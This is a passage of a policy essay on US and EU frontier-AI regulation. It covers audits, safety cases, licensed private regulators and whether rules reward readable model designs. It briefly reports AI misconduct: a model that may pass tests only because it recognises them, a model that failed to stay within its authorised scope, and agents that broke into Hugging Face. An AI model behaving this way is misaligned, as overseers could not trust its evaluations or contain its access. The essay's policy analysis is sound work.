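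The fines are small for companies of this size. The maximum is $1m for a first violation and $3m for later ones, or 0.2% and 0.6% of revenue for the smallest developer subject to the audit. A $3m fine is about 0.01% of the cost of a $25bn training run. Publicity and the risk that a bad audit will be used in a lawsuit probably matter more.

The computing threshold might also place more legal duties on a more readable model than on an opaque one with the same abilities. An ordinary model that took 10²⁵ calculations falls well below the threshold, but a ParityTransformer of similar ability would need 8 to 14 times as many and could exceed it. Legislators could avoid this by raising the threshold for designs that use computing power for readability.

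### California's voluntary assessments

California took a different approach to auditing with SB 813, which the governor approved on 9 September 2026 (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The bill creates independent verification organisations, which assess AI systems under rules that a state agency oversees. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, describes the framework as voluntary, so a developer that expects a poor assessment does not have to request one.

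CalMatters' *AB 1405* describes a related bill that includes a state registry of auditors and powers to investigate them and remove those who break the rules. This would help with the lemons problem in the assurance market.

An assessment could in principle reward an inspectable design. *SB 813*, the California State Assembly's analysis of an earlier version of the bill, distinguishes audits of compliance with state law from assessments against an "advanced safety standard". If someone wrote a standard that only inspectable systems could meet, an approved organisation could certify those systems, and buyers who wanted them could find them. But developers of opaque models would have no reason to help write it.

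Some supporters of auditing have wanted to offer developers legal protection in return. The first version of SB 813, in 2025, would have given certified developers some protection against lawsuits over injuries. That could have made opaque models more profitable, because a certificate based on tests would have reduced the share of harm their developers paid for. The Illinois Senate's text instead adds its duties to all other legal duties and doesn't limit anyone's existing rights. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act, so a victim can't sue for a breach of it, but they can still bring an ordinary lawsuit against a developer that passed its audit.

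### Washington's attempts to replace state law

In 2025, Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a larger bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A president can't cancel a state law by order, so overturning these laws depends on judges or on Congress.

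Illinois allows a developer to follow a federal rule instead of the state's, but only if the state finds the federal rule substantially equivalent. In the Senate's version, equivalence includes independent audits. The federal measures of 2026 were voluntary. Latham & Watkins report that an executive order in June set up a government review of new frontier models. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. No court can enforce it, though Trump called it morally binding.

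Federal law could therefore override the state frontier laws without hurting safe-by-design AI, because those laws never favoured it. A broad ban on state regulation would do more damage, because it could prevent a state from trying a stricter rule where one might work, such as requiring readable models for hiring.

### Why legislators avoid naming a design

*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) sorts regulation into four methods. Prescriptive rules specify what a company must build or do. Licensing requires a company to get permission before it acts. Performance-based rules set a required result and let the company choose how to achieve it. Management-based rules require a company to assess its own risks, write a plan and follow it. The American frontier AI laws are almost purely management-based, while the EU's rules for high-risk AI combine management-based rules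 with loosely defined performance standards.

Governments have moved towards the last two methods because companies usually know more than regulators about how to reach a goal cheaply. The gap in resources between them is large. Clark and Hadfield note that America's National Science Foundation, which believed it funded 83% of the country's academic computer science, spent about $6bn in total in 2017, while Google's parent company spent $16.5bn on research and development.

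<br>

There are other reasons for neutrality. A law that required today's best readable architecture might block a better one next year, much as the American double-hull rule shut out rival tanker designs. It could also give a monopoly to whoever owned the patents, which was the regulators' complaint about SawStop. And for general-purpose AI, there is no affordable readable design that a law could require.

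But a rule can favour one kind of design even if its wording is neutral. If a company can comply by testing, it gains no legal advantage from paying more for a design that needs less testing. In aviation, DO-333 lets manufacturers replace some tests with mathematical proof. An AI law could similarly leave the design open and excuse developers from some audits if they prove that a system can't exceed certain limits. None of the three state laws offers such an exemption.

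### Moving the burden of proof

Licensing of the kind Russell proposed would be much more demanding than current laws, but its effect on architecture would depend on whether the authority accepted tests or required proof. A long series of tests would also favour the largest developers, because smaller firms might not be able to afford it.

A safety case requires more than test results but less than proof. In September 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory national rules and for developers to make a safety case before frontier training continues. A developer could base its case on tests, monitoring and limits on what the model can reach, so an opaque model could pass. The developer would find it hardest to rule out that a capable model had behaved well only because it recognised the tests. A developer that could read the model's computations would have much better evidence on this point. Strict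 reviewers would therefore give that developer an advantage that no current law provides.

The deadline for a safety case also affects the choice of design. Once training is under way, the developer has already chosen the architecture and spent much of the money, so if its safety case fails, it will want to add safeguards and try again. If the case were due before training, the developer could still choose a different architecture, but it would have little evidence about a model that doesn't exist yet.

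### Licensed private regulators

Clark and Hadfield doubt that governments can keep up with AI, and they don't trust companies to regulate themselves. They propose regulatory markets, in which the government sets the required outcomes and licenses private regulators, and AI companies must buy regulatory services from one of them. The regulators compete to find better and cheaper ways of reaching the outcomes. For commercial drones, a government might set a maximum rate of accidents caused by attackers who feed false images to the software. One private regulator might require certain tests, and another a verified backup controller.

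Letting companies choose a private regulator could help safe-by-design AI, because a regulator that specialised in readable or verified systems could check them quickly and charge their makers less. But the most lenient regulator could also attract the most customers. Clark and Hadfield describe two failures of private checks, the credit-rating agencies before 2008 and the approval of the Boeing 737 MAX, and find more hopeful lessons in the certification of medical devices and the regulation of British lawyers.

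Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, model when such a market would fail. A private regulator first decides whether to pay for good methods of detecting unsafe work. AI companies see its choice and then decide whether to work safely. Good methods cost money, so the result depends on how the government pays the regulator.

As a simplified example, suppose good methods cost a regulator $1m, a careless regulator never catches anyone, and companies develop AI safely only if their regulator is careful. The government offers to pay $2m.

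| When the government pays | Careful regulator | Careless regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Always | Gains $1m | Gains $2m |
| Only for catching an unsafe company | Loses $1m | Gains nothing |
| Always, unless the regulator missed an unsafe company | Gains $1m | Gains nothing |

Paying regulators a bounty for catching unsafe companies fails because careful regulators deter the behaviour they would be paid to find. They then earn nothing and stop investing, and the companies go back to cutting corners. Only the third scheme makes careful regulation profitable. Bova and colleagues recommend it, with payments that are not too generous, since heavy regulation of low-risk AI would slow companies down for little benefit.

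The third scheme works only if the government eventually finds out what a regulator missed. For drones, it could do this by investigating crashes. A dangerous fault in a frontier model, however, might stay hidden until it caused a disaster, and until then a careless regulator would be paid as much as a careful one. Opacity therefore weakens regulators as well as developers' own checks. The model used to analyze the schemes does not cover architecture, because the companies in it choose only whether to take precautions.

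### What developers did without a mandate

In February 2026, Anthropic narrowed its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grow* quotes the new policy, under which the company will delay a dangerous model only while it believes it has a significant lead. The competitiveness argument predicts this change, since Anthropic no longer has to stop when it has a close rival.

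The state laws would not have prevented the change, because they let a developer rewrite its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, told Axios that companies had only themselves to blame for the race, because they had resisted turning their voluntary promises into law.

Some evidence from the same month points the other way. Anthropic refused to let the American military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The Defense Department cut its use of them, and OpenAI announced its own deal for classified work within hours. Anthropic lost a very large customer, but its app rose to the top of Apple's download chart, so the refusal seems to have won it many small customers, at least for a few days.

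OpenAI then accepted a bigger commercial cost. Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says the company dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. No law of the kind in the table required this. The decision doesn't fit a simple version of the competitiveness argument, in which developers always release their most capable product. But OpenAI had its own reasons to be careful, since its agents had broken into Hugging Face that July and another incident would have invited lawsuits and regulation.

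Anthropic changed the conditions for a delay and OpenAI delayed a model, but neither decision was about architecture. When a model exceeds its authority, its developer has reason to train it further, restrict its permissions and monitor it more closely, all of which leave the design opaque. Changing the architecture would mean starting again with a method that has never produced a competitive frontier model. Developers' restraint so far is evidence that they will accept months of delay for safety, even though delay hurts them in a race, but not that they would pay ten times as much for training.

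### Whether one market's rules spread

A large market's law can influence designs elsewhere. Companies may build one product for the whole world because separate versions cost more, or other governments may copy the law.

Illinois modelled its frontier AI safety law on those of California and New York. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have created a de facto national standard, because developers will offer the same models everywhere. The later laws are also stricter. California generally gives developers 15 days to report a serious incident. New York shortened this to 72 hours, and Illinois kept the 72-hour deadline and added an audit requirement.

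Europe's rules have also had some effect outside Europe. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's code of practice, and a safety report on a model sold in Europe describes the same model that Americans use. But Meta refused to sign, and foreign governments have not rushed to copy the AI Act. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, points out that the G7 countries' 2025 statement on AI never used the word "safety". Japan passed a law to promote AI, and commentators considered South Korea's AI law far friendlier to innovation than Europe's. The Trump administration lobbied against the AI Act and threatened tariffs over foreign digital rules. In 2026 the EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems, which fits the trend Kraus described.

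American pressure is only part of the explanation. A government may also become less willing to regulate once it has a company to protect. France had proposed extending the AI Act to general-purpose models, but 18 months later it joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for them. By then France had a promising AI company, Mistral, whose co-founder Cédric O, a former minister, warned that high compliance costs could put it out of business.

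In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) thinks governments are making a mistake by giving up safety rules for speed. He reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months, so a lead gained this way soon disappears. He also argues that good regulation can encourage innovation, but much of the research he cites on this is about pollution rules. Even if he is right about the national interest, a company may care a great deal about a lead that lasts six months.

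The rules that have spread are also the cheap ones. Once a developer has written a safety framework for California, it costs little to publish it in Illinois. Developers would weigh a rule about architecture differently. Suppose a country required a readable language model that cost $1bn to train, where an ordinary one cost $100m. A developer would build the readable model only if sales in that country could repay the $1bn, and it would keep selling the ordinary one everywhere else. Tanker owners couldn't vary the design by market in this way, because a ship built with a double hull has it at every port, including those that don't require one.
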